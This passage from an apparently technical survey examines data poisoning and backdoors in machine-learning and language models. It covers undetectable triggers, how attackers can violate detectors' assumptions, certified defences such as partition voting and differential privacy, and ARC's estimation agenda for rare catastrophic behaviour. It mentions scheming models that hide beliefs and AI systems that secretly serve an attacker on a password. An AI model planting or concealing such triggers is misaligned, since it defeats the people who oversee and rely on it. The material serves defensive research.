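The same paper proves that filtering out poison and learning a robust classifier are nearly equivalent tasks. Once a good filter has been applied, robust training works on the remaining data. In the other direction, a defender with a robust learner can split the data in two, train on one half and discard the examples in the other half that contradict the resulting classifier. The learner has to tolerate up to twice the overall share of poison, because one half may contain that much. Both procedures are efficient if robust training is efficient, which it is for linear classifiers with certain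 small modifications. So a defender in this setting can't avoid the filtering problem by finding a better training method.

### Poison that could have been natural

Even a defender with unlimited computing power may be unable to tell whether a dataset contains poison. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) pasted hats onto pictures of cats in ImageNet, a large image collection, and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier tended to label pictures containing hats as cats. Someone could have collected the same pictures innocently. An attacker may not even need to change the training data, since a model trained on the original ImageNet labels an unrelated picture "tennis ball" when a tennis ball is added to it.

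They conclude that every detector depends on assumptions about the clean data or the trigger. Some assume that poisoned examples form a separate cluster inside the model, others that the trigger is small or that the poison does not improve accuracy on clean examples. An attacker who knows the assumption can try to violate it. In the hat example, however, the only doubt is whether the hat counts as a backdoor. An estimator can find the hat and show what it does, regardless of what the person who supplied the pictures intended. This indistinguishability therefore does not protect an attacker who needs the trigger to stay secret.

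Khaddaj and colleagues assume instead that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. They measure a feature's strength by how much one more training example containing it changes the model's response to that feature. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. Their detector looks for the examples that contain the strongest feature and removes them. They see no reason for a defence to flag a weaker trigger, because the attacker could have done better by exploiting the stronger feature. The method can't catch poison that installs a trigger without containing it, because then no training example has the feature.

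The visibility of ordinary poison depends on how much of it there is. In *Pick your Poison*, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) measure this with a detectability game. A referee trains one image classifier on partly poisoned data and another on clean data, then gives the detector one of the two at random, along with a few trusted images. Their robustness game measures how often the trigger still works after a defender has tried to repair the model.

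Their detector first repairs the suspect model, then searches for a pattern that fools the original but not the repaired version. With a small square trigger, more poison made the attack both more effective and easier to detect:

| Dataset | Poisoned images | Trigger success | Detection score (0.5 is guessing) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
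| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

More poison also made the backdoor harder to remove. Repair using trusted images equal to 1% of the training data reduced the success rate of all six published attacks on CIFAR-10 to below 5% and lowered accuracy by at most two points. An attack designed against this repair spread its trigger over eight patterns and survived, but the detector caught it easily. An attacker who controlled the weights did better, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and a detection score of at most 0.66.

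These scores may underestimate what an estimator could achieve, because they come from one detector and the game does not provide the training data. Five marked images with wrong labels are hard to detect from the weights, but a search through the dataset could still find them.

### How training can use what no test can see

To plant a backdoor undetected, the attacker needs poisoned data that efficient training turns into a working trigger but that no efficient test can distinguish from clean data. These requirements conflict if the attacker poisons only the labels, because by Kaneko's lemma a defender can learn whatever training learns from those labels.

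However, training can preserve a structure without detecting it. Suppose an algorithm fills a network's first layer with numbers from a public file of measurement noise in D, instead of generating them from the seed. An attacker who supplies this file can hide a layered pattern in the numbers, as in the random-features construction. If continuous LWE is hard, the file and the model both pass every efficient test made without the key, and someone with the key can still reverse the classifier's answers. The file can be a tiny share of D. This algorithm is contrived, but honest contributors only have to supply random noise, not obfuscated programs.

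The perceptron, an older learning algorithm, preserves hidden structure without any special file. It starts with weights of zero and, after each mistake, adds the misclassified input to the weights or subtracts it. Suppose there is a secret vector k for which x·k is very close to a whole number for every input x. The weights w are sums and differences of inputs, so w·k is also close to a whole number. If x·k has a random error of 0.001 for each input, the typical error in w·k after 10,000 updates is only about 0.1. Someone who knows k can see the pattern in the weights, although the perceptron never detected it.

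Clean examples destroy this pattern because their products with k can be any number. A single clean update is enough to destroy it, and when one example in a million is poisoned, almost all updates are clean. The pattern is also not yet a trigger, because the model does not behave differently when an input contains k.

When a training method uses only averages over very large batches, its gradients are answers to statistical queries (SQ). If these gradients are practically the same for every direction v at the precision that training uses, the weights contain almost no information about v, and even the attacker's key is useless. So the SQ bounds that stop an estimator from finding v can also stop training from using it.

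For hidden poison to work, training has to copy details of individual examples into weights that honest data does not overwrite, and the model has to compute with those weights in a way the key can exploit. Quantities computed during training, such as the loss on a document or the size of an update, must also look normal, because the estimator can measure them too. Large language models memorize some individual documents and have spare capacity, so ordinary training may partly meet these requirements, but no known construction meets all of them with gradient descent on an ordinary network. *Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025), the latest version of their single-example proof, describes provably undetectable poisoning triggers as an open challenge.

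## Training methods that limit what a small share can do

A laboratory that cannot recognise poisoned data can still choose a training method that gives a few poisoned examples little influence. Some methods have a proof that the adversary fails, no matter what the examples contain or how much computing time went into writing them.

### Splitting the data and voting

The simplest is partition aggregation, which Levine and Feizi introduced in *Deep Partition Aggregation* (2020). It has three steps:

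1. A fixed hash function assigns each training example to one of k parts. The assignment depends only on the example itself, so adding or removing one example never moves another.
2. The laboratory trains a separate model on each part.
3. Every model votes on a new input, and the answer with the most votes wins.

Suppose there are 1,000 parts, and for some email 700 models vote "spam", 200 vote "not spam" and 100 vote "unsure". A poisoned example lands in one part, so it can change only one vote. At worst it turns a "spam" into a "not spam", which narrows the gap of 500 by two. The attacker therefore needs about 250 poisoned examples to force a tie, each in a different part whose model voted "spam". Deleting an honest example also counts as one change. Rewriting one counts as two, because the new version may land in another part.

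The proof assumes that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of the model trained on that part. Even a document containing a signature checker or an obfuscated program can therefore change only one vote. The proof uses no cryptographic assumption, and a secret key gives the attacker no advantage.

A public seed does no harm for the same reason. Levine and Feizi train model number i with the seed i, which anyone can predict. Knowing the seed may help an attacker write an example that takes over a model, but the proof already covers that, as well as an attacker who uses the public hash function to spread documents over different parts.

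A part's seed must not depend on the data in other parts. If the laboratory computed all the seeds from a hash of the whole dataset, as Choi and colleagues propose for ordinary training, one new document would change every seed and possibly every vote. The laboratory can avoid this by deriving the seeds from a random number drawn after it has committed to its data.

### One input at a time

The gap between the votes differs from input to input, so a certificate for one email does not cover another, or even the same email with a trigger added. But the operator can also count the votes on the email with the trigger. Suppose the laboratory is confident that at most 200 of its documents are poisoned. If the vote on an incoming email is 700 to 200, models trained without the poison would have given the same answer, even though the voting models were trained on the poisoned data. *On Practical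 Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) points out that this protects against a trigger unless the trigger also fools models trained on clean data.

Partition aggregation therefore helps with flagging, one of the six estimator tasks. An operator can trust answers with a wide gap and be careful with the rest, though models trained on clean data also disagree on difficult inputs. The method does not show whether a trigger exists, because ruling one out would require a wide gap on every possible input.

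The price is accuracy, because each model sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi report these results for handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs:

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy | Changes tolerated for half of the test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
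| CIFAR-10 | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| Traffic signs | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

The certificate cannot exceed half the number of parts, and using more parts helps only if the models stay accurate. With 1,000 parts on CIFAR-10, each model learns from about 50 images and is right 23% of the time. The method does much better against an attacker who can only change labels, because every model can then learn from all the images without their labels. There, it tolerated 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 with 89.0% accuracy.

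*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) obtains larger certificates by using each example to train several models, in a carefully chosen pattern. Such improvements may have a limit. According to the conjecture in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), if accurate answers require n clean examples, a dataset of N examples can tolerate only about N/n poisoned ones. If the conjecture holds, partition aggregation with the most data-efficient learner would be optimal up to a constant factor. If a language model needed ten million documents to answer well, a dataset of a billion could tolerate on the order of 100 poisoned documents. For comparison, Souly and colleagues needed 250 to install their backdoor.

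### Voting on text

Language models write one token at a time, and a change to one token affects everything after it. In *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, Ghitu and Wicker (2026) therefore have the models vote on each token. All the models continue from the same text, and the winning token is added to that text before the next vote. The closest vote determines the certificate for the passage.

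They also distinguish between preventing any change and preventing a particular harmful one. Suppose that 400 of 1,000 models vote for "Use", 380 for "Try" and ten for a harmful continuation, with the other votes scattered. About ten poisoned examples can turn "Use" into "Try", a change that may not matter. Making the harmful continuation win takes 254, because it has to overtake both words.

In their largest test, they divided 50,000 examples of software tool use into 500 parts and fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter language model on each. For the median test prompt, an attacker would have to poison at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to make the agent issue a different valid tool call. The agent chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% before fine-tuning. Running the 500 models one after another on a single processor took 150 seconds per answer, compared with 0.3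 seconds for one model.

The certificates were weaker for models of up to four billion parameters trained on human preferences, using 20 parts. With nine poisoned examples, ordinary voting could guarantee the first token of the answer for only 10 to 46% of prompts, depending on the model. Real attacks did much less damage than the worst case. One that poisoned 10% of the preference data succeeded 48.9% of the time against a single model and 5.7% against the ensemble.

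These certificates cover only the fine-tuning data. All the models in an ensemble start from the same pretrained weights, so a trigger planted during pretraining could be in all of them and determine the outcome of the vote. To certify pretraining against 250 poisoned documents this way, a laboratory would have to pretrain at least 500 models from scratch, each on about 0.2% of the data.

### Noise the attacker cannot predict

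Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can affect a result. A randomized training algorithm is ε-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example and any set S of possible models,

P(Train(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(Train(D′) ∈ S).

A common way to achieve a version of differential privacy is to clip each example's gradient to a maximum size and add random noise to every update. Ma, Zhu and Hsu (2019), in *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners*, use the definition of differential privacy to bound the effect of poisoning. Each example an attacker changes multiplies the probability that training produces a model that responds to the trigger by at most e^ε, so changing k examples multiplies it by at most e^(kε).

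Suppose ε is 0.1 and a model trained on clean data has a one-in-a-million chance of responding to the trigger. Ten poisoned examples can raise this chance to at most 2.7 in a million, and 100 can raise it to at most 2.2%. With 139 or more, the bound exceeds 100% and gives no protection. If ε is 0.01, 250 examples can raise the chance to only about 12 in a million. However, a smaller ε requires more noise, which usually makes the model less accurate.

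Many practical methods satisfy a weaker condition that adds a small number δ to the right-hand side. The δ matters when a clean model would never respond to the trigger, such as a valid signature. Without it, the probability that the trained model responds would stay at zero no matter how many examples the attacker poisoned. With δ at one in a million and ε at 0.1, the bound for 100 poisoned examples is about 21%. In Ma and colleagues' experiments, attacks on private learners worked once enough of the data was poisoned, though less well than the theory allows.

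All these probabilities come from the noise. Ma and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the data, the algorithm and the noise distribution, but not the values drawn. If the seed is public before the attacker writes the poisoned examples, the attacker can calculate those values. An attacker who wants a weight to end at 3.0 and knows the noise will add 0.2 can aim for 2.8. Clipping still limits how much one example can contribute to each update, but the probability bound no longer applies.

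If the laboratory draws the seed after fixing the data, the bound applies in full. Publishing the seed later may reveal private information about people in the data, but it does not weaken the protection against poisoning, because the attacker can no longer change the poison. The attacker may even study the finished weights before choosing an input, since S can include every model for which the attacker could find one that works. (If a generator expands a short seed into the noise, the bound holds only for outcomes that an efficient test could recognise, and only if the generator is secure.)

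### Certificates for poison and trigger together

A backdoor attacker changes both the training data and the input, and newer certificates cover the two changes together. *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy* (2026) calculates the smallest possible δ for every ε, instead of using a single (ε, δ) pair. The resulting curves can be combined numerically, so one certificate can cover noise added to the input together with either private training or partition aggregation. The experiments use MNIST and CIFAR-10.

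In *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences*, Rose and Oprea (2026) train each model on a small random sample of the data. They add noise to the training and test images, and sometimes to the training labels. An f-divergence, such as total variation distance, measures how different two probability distributions are. The certificate uses one to bound how far an attack can move the distribution of the noisy data, and therefore how many of the models' votes it can change.

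For example, suppose that 1% of the images are poisoned and each model trains on 50 images drawn at random. About 60% of the samples then contain no poison. Suppose the attacker can move each poisoned image, and the test image, by a distance of at most 1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 2. Averaged over the possible numbers of poisoned images in a sample, the attack can shift at most 23.5% of the votes. An answer with 75% of the votes therefore keeps a majority.

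Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for each MNIST experiment and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 experiment. In telling the digits 1 and 7 apart, their method still guaranteed a correct answer on over 45% of test images when 2% of the training images (about 260) were poisoned. An earlier method that adds noise without sampling gave no useful guarantee when more than 0.5% were poisoned.

This certificate requires a limit on how far the attacker can change each image. On MNIST, such a limit gave almost no benefit over sampling alone once the attacker could move images by a distance of 2. The limit does not apply to someone who publishes web pages, because they can write anything, including a trigger phrase. Like differential privacy, the method also relies on random draws that the attacker cannot predict.

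### Following every possible update

In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyse a single model trained by gradient descent. For each weight, they calculate an interval that contains every value a poisoning attack of a given size could have produced so far. At each training step, they widen the intervals to cover the effect of the worst possible poisoned examples on any weights within them. If the finished model gives the same answer to an input for all weights in the final intervals, no attack of that size can change the answer.

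Suppose a batch has 100 examples, training clips each example's gradient to between −1 and 1, and the learning rate is 0.1. Replacing one example changes the average gradient by at most 0.02 and the weight by at most 0.002. Over 100 steps, these direct changes can add up to 0.2. The interval of possible weights grows faster than that, because changing the weight also changes the gradients of the honest examples.

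The attacker in this analysis knows the initial weights and the order of the data, so the results still hold when the seed is public. Calculating the intervals typically takes less than twice as long as normal training. But the method assumes the worst case for every weight at once, which no real attack could achieve, and the intervals become too wide to be useful in deep networks or long training runs.

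Sosnin and colleagues tested it on a small network that predicts electricity use, and on the last layers of networks that read medical scans or steer a car. For the medical network, they fine-tuned one layer on batches of 6,000 retinal scans, half of them from a class whose labels might be wrong. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above that of the model before fine-tuning until about 600 labels per batch were wrong. The guarantee against triggers was much weaker. Even without any poison, the certified accuracy fell below 50% when the attacker could change each pixel by 0.009.

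On MNIST with wrong labels, the method never did better than partition aggregation, which needed 3,000 models. *Abstract Gradient Training* (Sosnin, Wicker and colleagues, 2025) calculates tighter intervals with mixed-integer programming, a slower but more exact optimization method. It also uses the intervals to study privacy and the removal of training data. Neither paper certifies a language model.

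### Removing a trigger without finding it

A defender can also accept that a model may contain a backdoor and avoid relying on its answer to any suspicious input. The subtraction method for linear functions in an earlier section works this way. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) extends the idea to several other kinds of task. Its methods work against any backdoor, even an undetectable one, as long as the suspect model is accurate on almost all random inputs, which the defender can check with labelled examples. Inputs must also be uniformly distributed, and the correct labels must closely follow a simple type of function.

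For a linear function of real numbers, subtraction no longer works, because x − r may lie outside the range in which the model is accurate. The defender instead picks two random points on a line through the suspicious input x, so that each point on its own is uniformly distributed. If the model outputs 9 at a distance of 4 from x and 13 at a distance of 6, a straight line through these values gives 1 at x. The defender uses this value instead of the model's own output at x, which might be 50. The defender repeats this several times and takes the median, in case the model was wrong at some of the points. For a polynomial of degree d, the defender needs d + 1 points.

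This works only if the model is extremely accurate. When inputs have many dimensions, the two points are usually far from x, so extending the line magnifies small errors. With 1,000 input coordinates, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.01 requires the model to be correct to within 5 × 10⁻⁷ on most inputs.

Every yes-or-no function of bits is a weighted sum of parity functions. Goldwasser and colleagues assume that each weight is either zero or at least some minimum size, which is true of shallow decision trees. The defender queries the suspect model to find out which parity functions matter, then discards the model and estimates their weights from labelled examples. Every sufficiently accurate model leads to the same list of parity functions, so the attacker cannot influence the result through the model. For trees of depth three, the method requires the suspect model to be wrong on at most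 about 0.04% of inputs.

These labelled examples are assumed to be clean, but a victim of poisoning may have only the poisoned dataset. This need not be a serious problem, because a poisoned share of one in a million can shift each estimated weight by at most about two in a million.

If the assumptions hold, these methods neutralize every kind of trigger, including those that require a key. Randomized smoothing is weaker because it queries the model near the suspicious input, where an attacker could have corrupted all the answers. But no such method can work for every task, because if the correct labels follow no pattern, the correct label for the suspicious input can't be inferred from the model's answers to other inputs. For language models, nobody knows how to infer the right reply to a prompt from the model's replies to random, unrelated prompts.

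### Knowing where the data came from

Other proposals try to keep poison out of the data or make it easier to trace. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (2026), a rough research note, considers attackers who want future AI systems to secretly serve them, sometimes only after receiving a password. Its preferred plan is for companies to keep a tamper-proof record of all training data, filter the data, test the finished model and prevent anyone from replacing it. Forethought suspects that leading companies currently do only the testing.

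Records of where documents came from could also make partition aggregation more useful. If the laboratory assigned whole websites, rather than single documents, to parts, a site with 10,000 poisoned pages would control only one vote. An attacker would need hundreds of sites, which is harder but not impossible.

Forethought lists several open questions for experiments. One is whether a defender can remove an unknown password by training ten other passwords into the model and then training them out again. Another is whether an attacker who obtains the weights halfway through training could make a backdoored copy, then find harmless-looking data that would move the real model towards it. Forethought suggests adding data generated during training only if the company has tracked and checked its origin.

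It also suggests keeping the filter's details secret if attackers could otherwise revise their poison until it passes. That would conflict with a fully public training algorithm. A laboratory could resolve the conflict by publishing the filter after committing to the data, but it might then need a new filter for its next model.

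## Guarantees that hold for a training process and not for arbitrary weights

Methods such as voting and differential privacy limit how much a few examples can change a model. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) hopes instead to estimate from a model's weights how likely it is to misbehave. To help with this, a second process would run alongside training and record what training adds to the model. Developers would then train the model to lower the estimate. Under the usual cryptographic assumptions, no efficient estimator works for arbitrary weights, so ARC seeks good estimates only for weights that a training process has found.

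### A random formula and a chosen one

ARC's example is a model that behaves catastrophically exactly when its input satisfies a 3-SAT formula F. The probability of catastrophe on a random input is then the share of all assignments that satisfy F. A random assignment satisfies a clause with three different variables with probability 7/8, because only one of the eight ways of setting them fails. If F has C clauses and the estimator treats them as independent, it estimates this probability as (7/8)^C. For 100 variables and 1,000 clauses, that is about 10⁻⁵⁸.

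This estimate may be wrong for a particular F, and nobody knows an efficient way to tell in general whether F has any solution. But (7/8)^C is exactly the average over randomly drawn formulas with C clauses. ARC considers it a reasonable estimate if F was drawn this way.

If someone chose F, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose they pick an assignment x₀ and then draw only clauses that x₀ satisfies. F now has at least one solution among the 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, so the true share of assignments that satisfy F is at least 8 × 10⁻³¹, more than 10²⁷ times the estimate.

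A better estimator might detect traces of how F was chosen. ARC describes one that counts how often each variable appears with and without negation. In the chosen formula, a variable's sign agrees with x₀ in four sevenths of its appearances, so the counts are unbalanced. But whoever chooses F can balance them by favouring clauses in which x₀ satisfies only one of the three literals.

ARC wants the estimator to learn how F came about instead of guessing it from the formula. If training selected F, then some process no slower than training had the information needed to detect that F was not random. ARC calls this an "existence proof". It hopes to start from the estimate for a random network and correct it each time training adds something non-random.

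A poisoning adversary can break this argument. Suppose the adversary chose the formula F on their own computer before training began, and training then copied F into the weights from a document. Copying a formula requires no information about whether it has a planted solution, so observing the copying does not reveal whether F has one.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center turned this hope into a conjecture, the matching sampling principle. Its "train and explain" form has four components:

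- T, the training algorithm, turns a string z of random bits into weights W = T(z).
- E, the explaining algorithm, reads the same z and writes an explanation π. It may take at most a constant factor longer than T.
- M(W, c, x) is the output of the network with weights W, for instance 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. Its input consists of a context c and a remainder x.
- G, the estimator, receives W, π, c and a tolerance ε, and estimates the average output over random x. It may take about as long as 1/ε² runs of the network.

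ARC calls z the seed. It needs a different letter here because it includes the random choice of training data as well as the initial weights. The conjecture is that every architecture has a G such that, for every T, there is an E for which the following holds at every ε:

mean over z and c of (G(W, π, c, ε) − mean over x of M(W, c, x))² ≤ ε² · mean over z and c of Var_x M(W, c, x)

This is the standard of matching ordinary sampling from an earlier section, now averaged over training runs as well as contexts.

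An explanation π can correct an estimate that wrongly assumes independence. Suppose a small circuit outputs 1 if "x₁ and x₂" and "x₂ and x₃" are both true. To estimate the probability of a 1 on uniformly random inputs, an estimator that treats the two halves as independent multiplies 1/4 by 1/4 and gets 1/16. The correct answer is 1/8 because both halves use x₂, and π would include this fact. For a large network, π might be as long as the list of weights and just as unreadable to people.

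The context is random so that E can't just work out the average output and write it into π. G has to be able to use π to answer many different questions about the network.

ARC also requires G to be "mechanistic", a word it has not defined formally. Roughly, G must not assume that inputs it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has examined. Suppose π suggests an average output of 0, and G runs the network on 100 inputs and gets 1 each time. Sampling would estimate the average as 1. A mechanistic estimator counts only the cases it has checked and gives an estimate of 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, unless π gives a reason for the pattern to continue. The rule is meant for models that behave well on every input a tester tries.

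### Giving some of the random bits to an adversary

The error bound is an average over z, and therefore over training data that nobody chose. A short calculation shows how much the bound weakens if an adversary chooses some of that data.

Let B be the right-hand side of the bound. Suppose the adversary sets k bits of z after seeing all the others, including those that determine the initial weights. This leaves 2^k options. The largest squared error among them is at most the sum of all 2^k errors, which is 2^k times their average. Averaging over the other bits gives

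mean squared error under attack ≤ 2^k · mean squared error without attack ≤ 2^k · B.

Without further assumptions, no smaller factor is possible. If only one of the 2^k options has a non-zero error each time, the adversary can always pick that one.

For k = 10 the factor is 1,024. G can compensate by using a smaller ε, but then takes 1,024 times as long, which soon becomes hopeless as k grows. With ε = 10⁻⁶, G already needs as much time as 10¹² runs of the network. If the output is 0 or 1, its variance is at most 1/4, so B is at most 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. Six characters of plain text contain 42 bits, and multiplying 2.5 × 10⁻¹³ by 2⁴² gives more than 1. A bound that large guarantees nothing, because the squared error of a probability estimate can't exceed 1.

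The 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiment contained about 420,000 tokens. If an attacker had only one free yes-or-no choice per token, the factor would exceed 10^126,000. (If honest sources could never have produced the poisoned documents, the average over z does not include them, and the guarantee does not apply to them at all.)

A bound this large gives no protection, but it does not show that an attack exists. The calculation does not depend on T, so it gives the same factor even for a laboratory that deletes the adversary's documents before training. To demonstrate an attack, someone would have to find documents that mislead G.

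The real loss may also be much smaller. If G's errors were normally distributed across runs, the largest of 2^k squared errors would be about 1.4 times k times the average, or 58 times the average for 42 bits. ARC makes a similar calculation for networks that behave like a new random function for each W. Even if someone picked the worst W, G could compete with sampling by multiplying its running time by the length of W.

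Differential privacy would give a guarantee without any assumption about the errors. If T and E together are differentially private with a parameter of 0.01, and the laboratory draws the noise after fixing the data, then 250 poisoned documents can multiply the mean squared error by at most about 12, the same factor as for trigger probabilities in the previous section. E has to be private too because G reads E's explanation.

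Ordinary sampling does not lose accuracy in this way, because the tester draws the inputs after W exists. A defender can therefore use sampling to check G. If G's estimate of the failure rate is one in a billion and the true rate is one in a thousand, 10,000 random inputs will produce about ten failures. Poison can hide a serious error in G only if the behaviour is too rare for such tests, but ARC wants G for rare behaviour.

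When a trigger is as rare as a cryptographic one, the bound does not help even if it holds, because an estimator that always returns zero satisfies it. The same is true for the hash model.

### An explainer that already has the key

Another way to apply the conjecture is to treat the dataset as a fixed part of T. Poisoning the data then gives a different training algorithm, which the conjecture also covers because it applies to every T. The factor 2^k disappears because the remaining random bits are sampled honestly.

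However, the conjecture is only that a suitable E exists. Suppose a document contains a string y that the adversary computed by running a pseudorandom generator on a secret x₀. T builds a network that misbehaves on any input that the generator turns into y. One possible E contains x₀ as a constant and writes "x₀ is a trigger" into π. Only the adversary could write this program, because no one else knows x₀.

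ARC noticed the same problem with explanations. The main form of its principle states that a good explanation π exists for all weights W, but ARC remarks that this is of little use if nobody can find π. It therefore introduced E to find π, but with poisoned data, E is itself difficult to find.

Cryptographers avoid this by fixing the defender's program before drawing the key, as Kaneko does in defining asymmetry. The corresponding requirement would be a single E that takes the code of T and the data as input and works for every T and dataset, so it can't contain a key drawn later.

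A single E probably cannot work for every T and every dataset, though. If T copies the data straight into the weights, the data can describe any network, and E has time to read the data only a few times before it has to explain the network. ARC rejects a similar demand, accuracy on every context c, as excessive. In that case, π could not help because E writes it without seeing c. Here, E sees the data but has almost no time to analyse it. Limiting the adversary to a small share of the data does not change this, since T could copy a single marked document.

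A laboratory needs a narrower guarantee that covers gradient descent on ordinary networks when an adversary wrote a small part of the training data. ARC has not stated such a guarantee in general, but one of its research problems comes close. In that problem, the network has a very wide hidden layer with random weights, and gradient descent trains only the weights after that layer to match an arbitrary target function. ARC asks for a single algorithm that reads the full record of training and outputs π in time proportional to the record's length. Such an algorithm contains no secrets, and because the target function is arbitrary, an adversary could have chosen part of that function.

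ARC reports substantial progress on this problem but no solution. It approximates the network by a polynomial, whose coefficients go into π, and believes that E can update them during training. It has not found a way to combine them into an estimate fast enough. Even a full solution would give only the average output on normally distributed inputs, and an attacker will choose inputs that such a distribution practically never produces.

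### Why ARC watches training

ARC watches training mainly because of obfuscation. In a 2026 overview of the research programme for ARC, Mike Winer writes that if someone could obfuscate a model's weights, analysing the finished model would be hopeless in the worst case. ARC's answer is to note each new structure as training adds it to the weights.

For example, a model might learn that certain chemicals improve refrigerators but destroy the ozone layer, and use this fact in a harmful plan. Extracting the fact from the finished weights may be infeasible. If E added the fact to π when the model learned it, G could take it into account. Winer calls such an overseer "epistemically competitive" with the model.

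This works against obfuscation that happens during training, because E would have recorded the readable routine before gradient descent scrambled it. But if the adversary obfuscated a program before putting it into the data, training never produces a readable version for E to record.

According to Winer's overview, ARC wants G to analyse the model mechanistically but is willing to learn about the outside world from samples, for instance how often people ask for help with homework. This is because gradient descent has optimised the model heavily, possibly to fool us, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. A footnote makes an exception for "fears of data poisoning."

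A search for unlucky weights shows the difference between a training process and arbitrary weights. Suppose T tries many candidate weights and keeps the set whose average output is, by chance, furthest from what its structure suggests. If E observes the search, it can detect that the weights are unlucky and record this in π. ARC accepts that G could not verify this and would have to rely on E. If an adversary runs the search before submitting any data, E receives only the winning candidate and does not observe the search.

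The same difficulty arises if an explanation is a short description that a program can quickly expand into the weights, which is ARC's best guess about the form of an explanation. The string y has such a description, x₀, but no efficient algorithm can find x₀ from y. ARC is unsure whether a process running alongside training would have time to find the right compression. The process would not have time if training only copied y, because training never computed y from x₀.

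David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC for a year, doubts that the goal is clearly defined. When critics object that tiny probabilities are impossible to estimate, ARC often replies that its estimates need only reflect what the model or stochastic gradient descent (SGD) "knows". Matolcsi considers two things this could mean.

If a scheming model explicitly estimates the probability that it will get a chance to act, the task is to extract a belief that the model is hiding. That is an older problem, and Matolcsi doesn't see how passing probability distributions through the network would help. Alternatively, the knowledge could consist of expectations that are implicit in the weights because they improved performance. Matolcsi tried hard to understand this second meaning but could not explain it. His test case is the probability that ChatGPT, given a prompt of ten random dictionary words, writes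 at least 100 words and ends with "I want to kill you". It is hard to say what information SGD has about that probability.

The train-and-explain form partly meets this objection, because it is stated in terms of running times and errors, not knowledge. But events as rare as the one in Matolcsi's example barely affect the squared error, so the form does not determine how accurate an estimate of such an event should be.

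With a planted trigger, the standard fails under either meaning. The attacker has x₀, but SGD never processed it, and the model first receives it when the attacker uses it. An estimator could therefore match all the information available to SGD and the model and still miss the trigger.

*Obstacles in ARC's agenda* raises a related problem. An explanation must be able to include a scheme that doesn't affect the model's performance in training, but it can't include everything else that doesn't affect performance. In a 2026 comment on it, someone who had returned to ARC wrote that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions.

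### What ARC has proved and measured

ARC began with random objects. By late 2025, it had methods that compete with sampling on several problems. One of these problems, estimating how many assignments satisfy a particular random formula, resembles ARC's 3-SAT example. ARC later presented the methods as general methods for averages of random products.

ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) compares the whole plan to a proof by induction. Networks with random initial weights are the base case, and updating the explanation after each training step is the inductive step. An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is a network in which every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer.

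Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) settle much of the base case in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*. Their method starts from the known distribution of inputs and approximates how that distribution changes from layer to layer, without running the network on any input. It represents each distribution by its cumulants, a series of numbers that begins with the means and covariances and continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a normal one.

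For a fixed number of layers of width n, the method provably reaches a squared error of order ε² in time proportional to n/ε², whereas sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². The proof requires polynomial activation functions and an ε² that shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

In experiments with ReLU networks of width 256, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of about 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with four. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order. These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In running time, the unoptimized programs are often slower than sampling.

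The advantage was greatest for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation with a test of whether a value exceeds 3, so that the average output became a small probability. Using as much computation as sampling needs for 5,695 inputs, their method estimated probabilities of about one in 570,000 with a relative error below 30%. Sampling with the same computation would usually produce no such event and would do worse on average than a guess of zero. The result supports ARC's view that examining weights can uncover behavior that tests miss. But a random network contains no planted trigger, and one in 570,000 is far larger than the hash model's 10⁻⁷⁷.

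The base case is also incomplete, because the methods break down as networks get deeper. In June 2026 ARC opened a public contest to find better estimators for random networks. The first round uses networks with eight hidden layers of width 256, and at least $100,000 in prizes is planned for later rounds.

There are far fewer results for trained networks. Wu and colleagues trained a small network to imitate another, using their estimates in place of samples. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training, perhaps because the method's guarantees hold only for random weights. Jacob Hilton's talk *Low probability estimation* describes earlier work, done before the team turned to random networks, in which estimates from a model's internals outperformed naive sampling.

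ARC's *AlgZoo* (2026) is a collection of trained networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, small enough to study by hand. ARC has worked longest on three that find the position of the second-largest number in a list:

| Parameters | Length of list | Accuracy | ARC's estimate of the accuracy from the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | All but about 1 in 13,000 | Far more efficient than sampling |
| 32 | 3 | 98.5% | Roughly as efficient as sampling |
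| 432 | 10 | 95.3% | None that competes with sampling |

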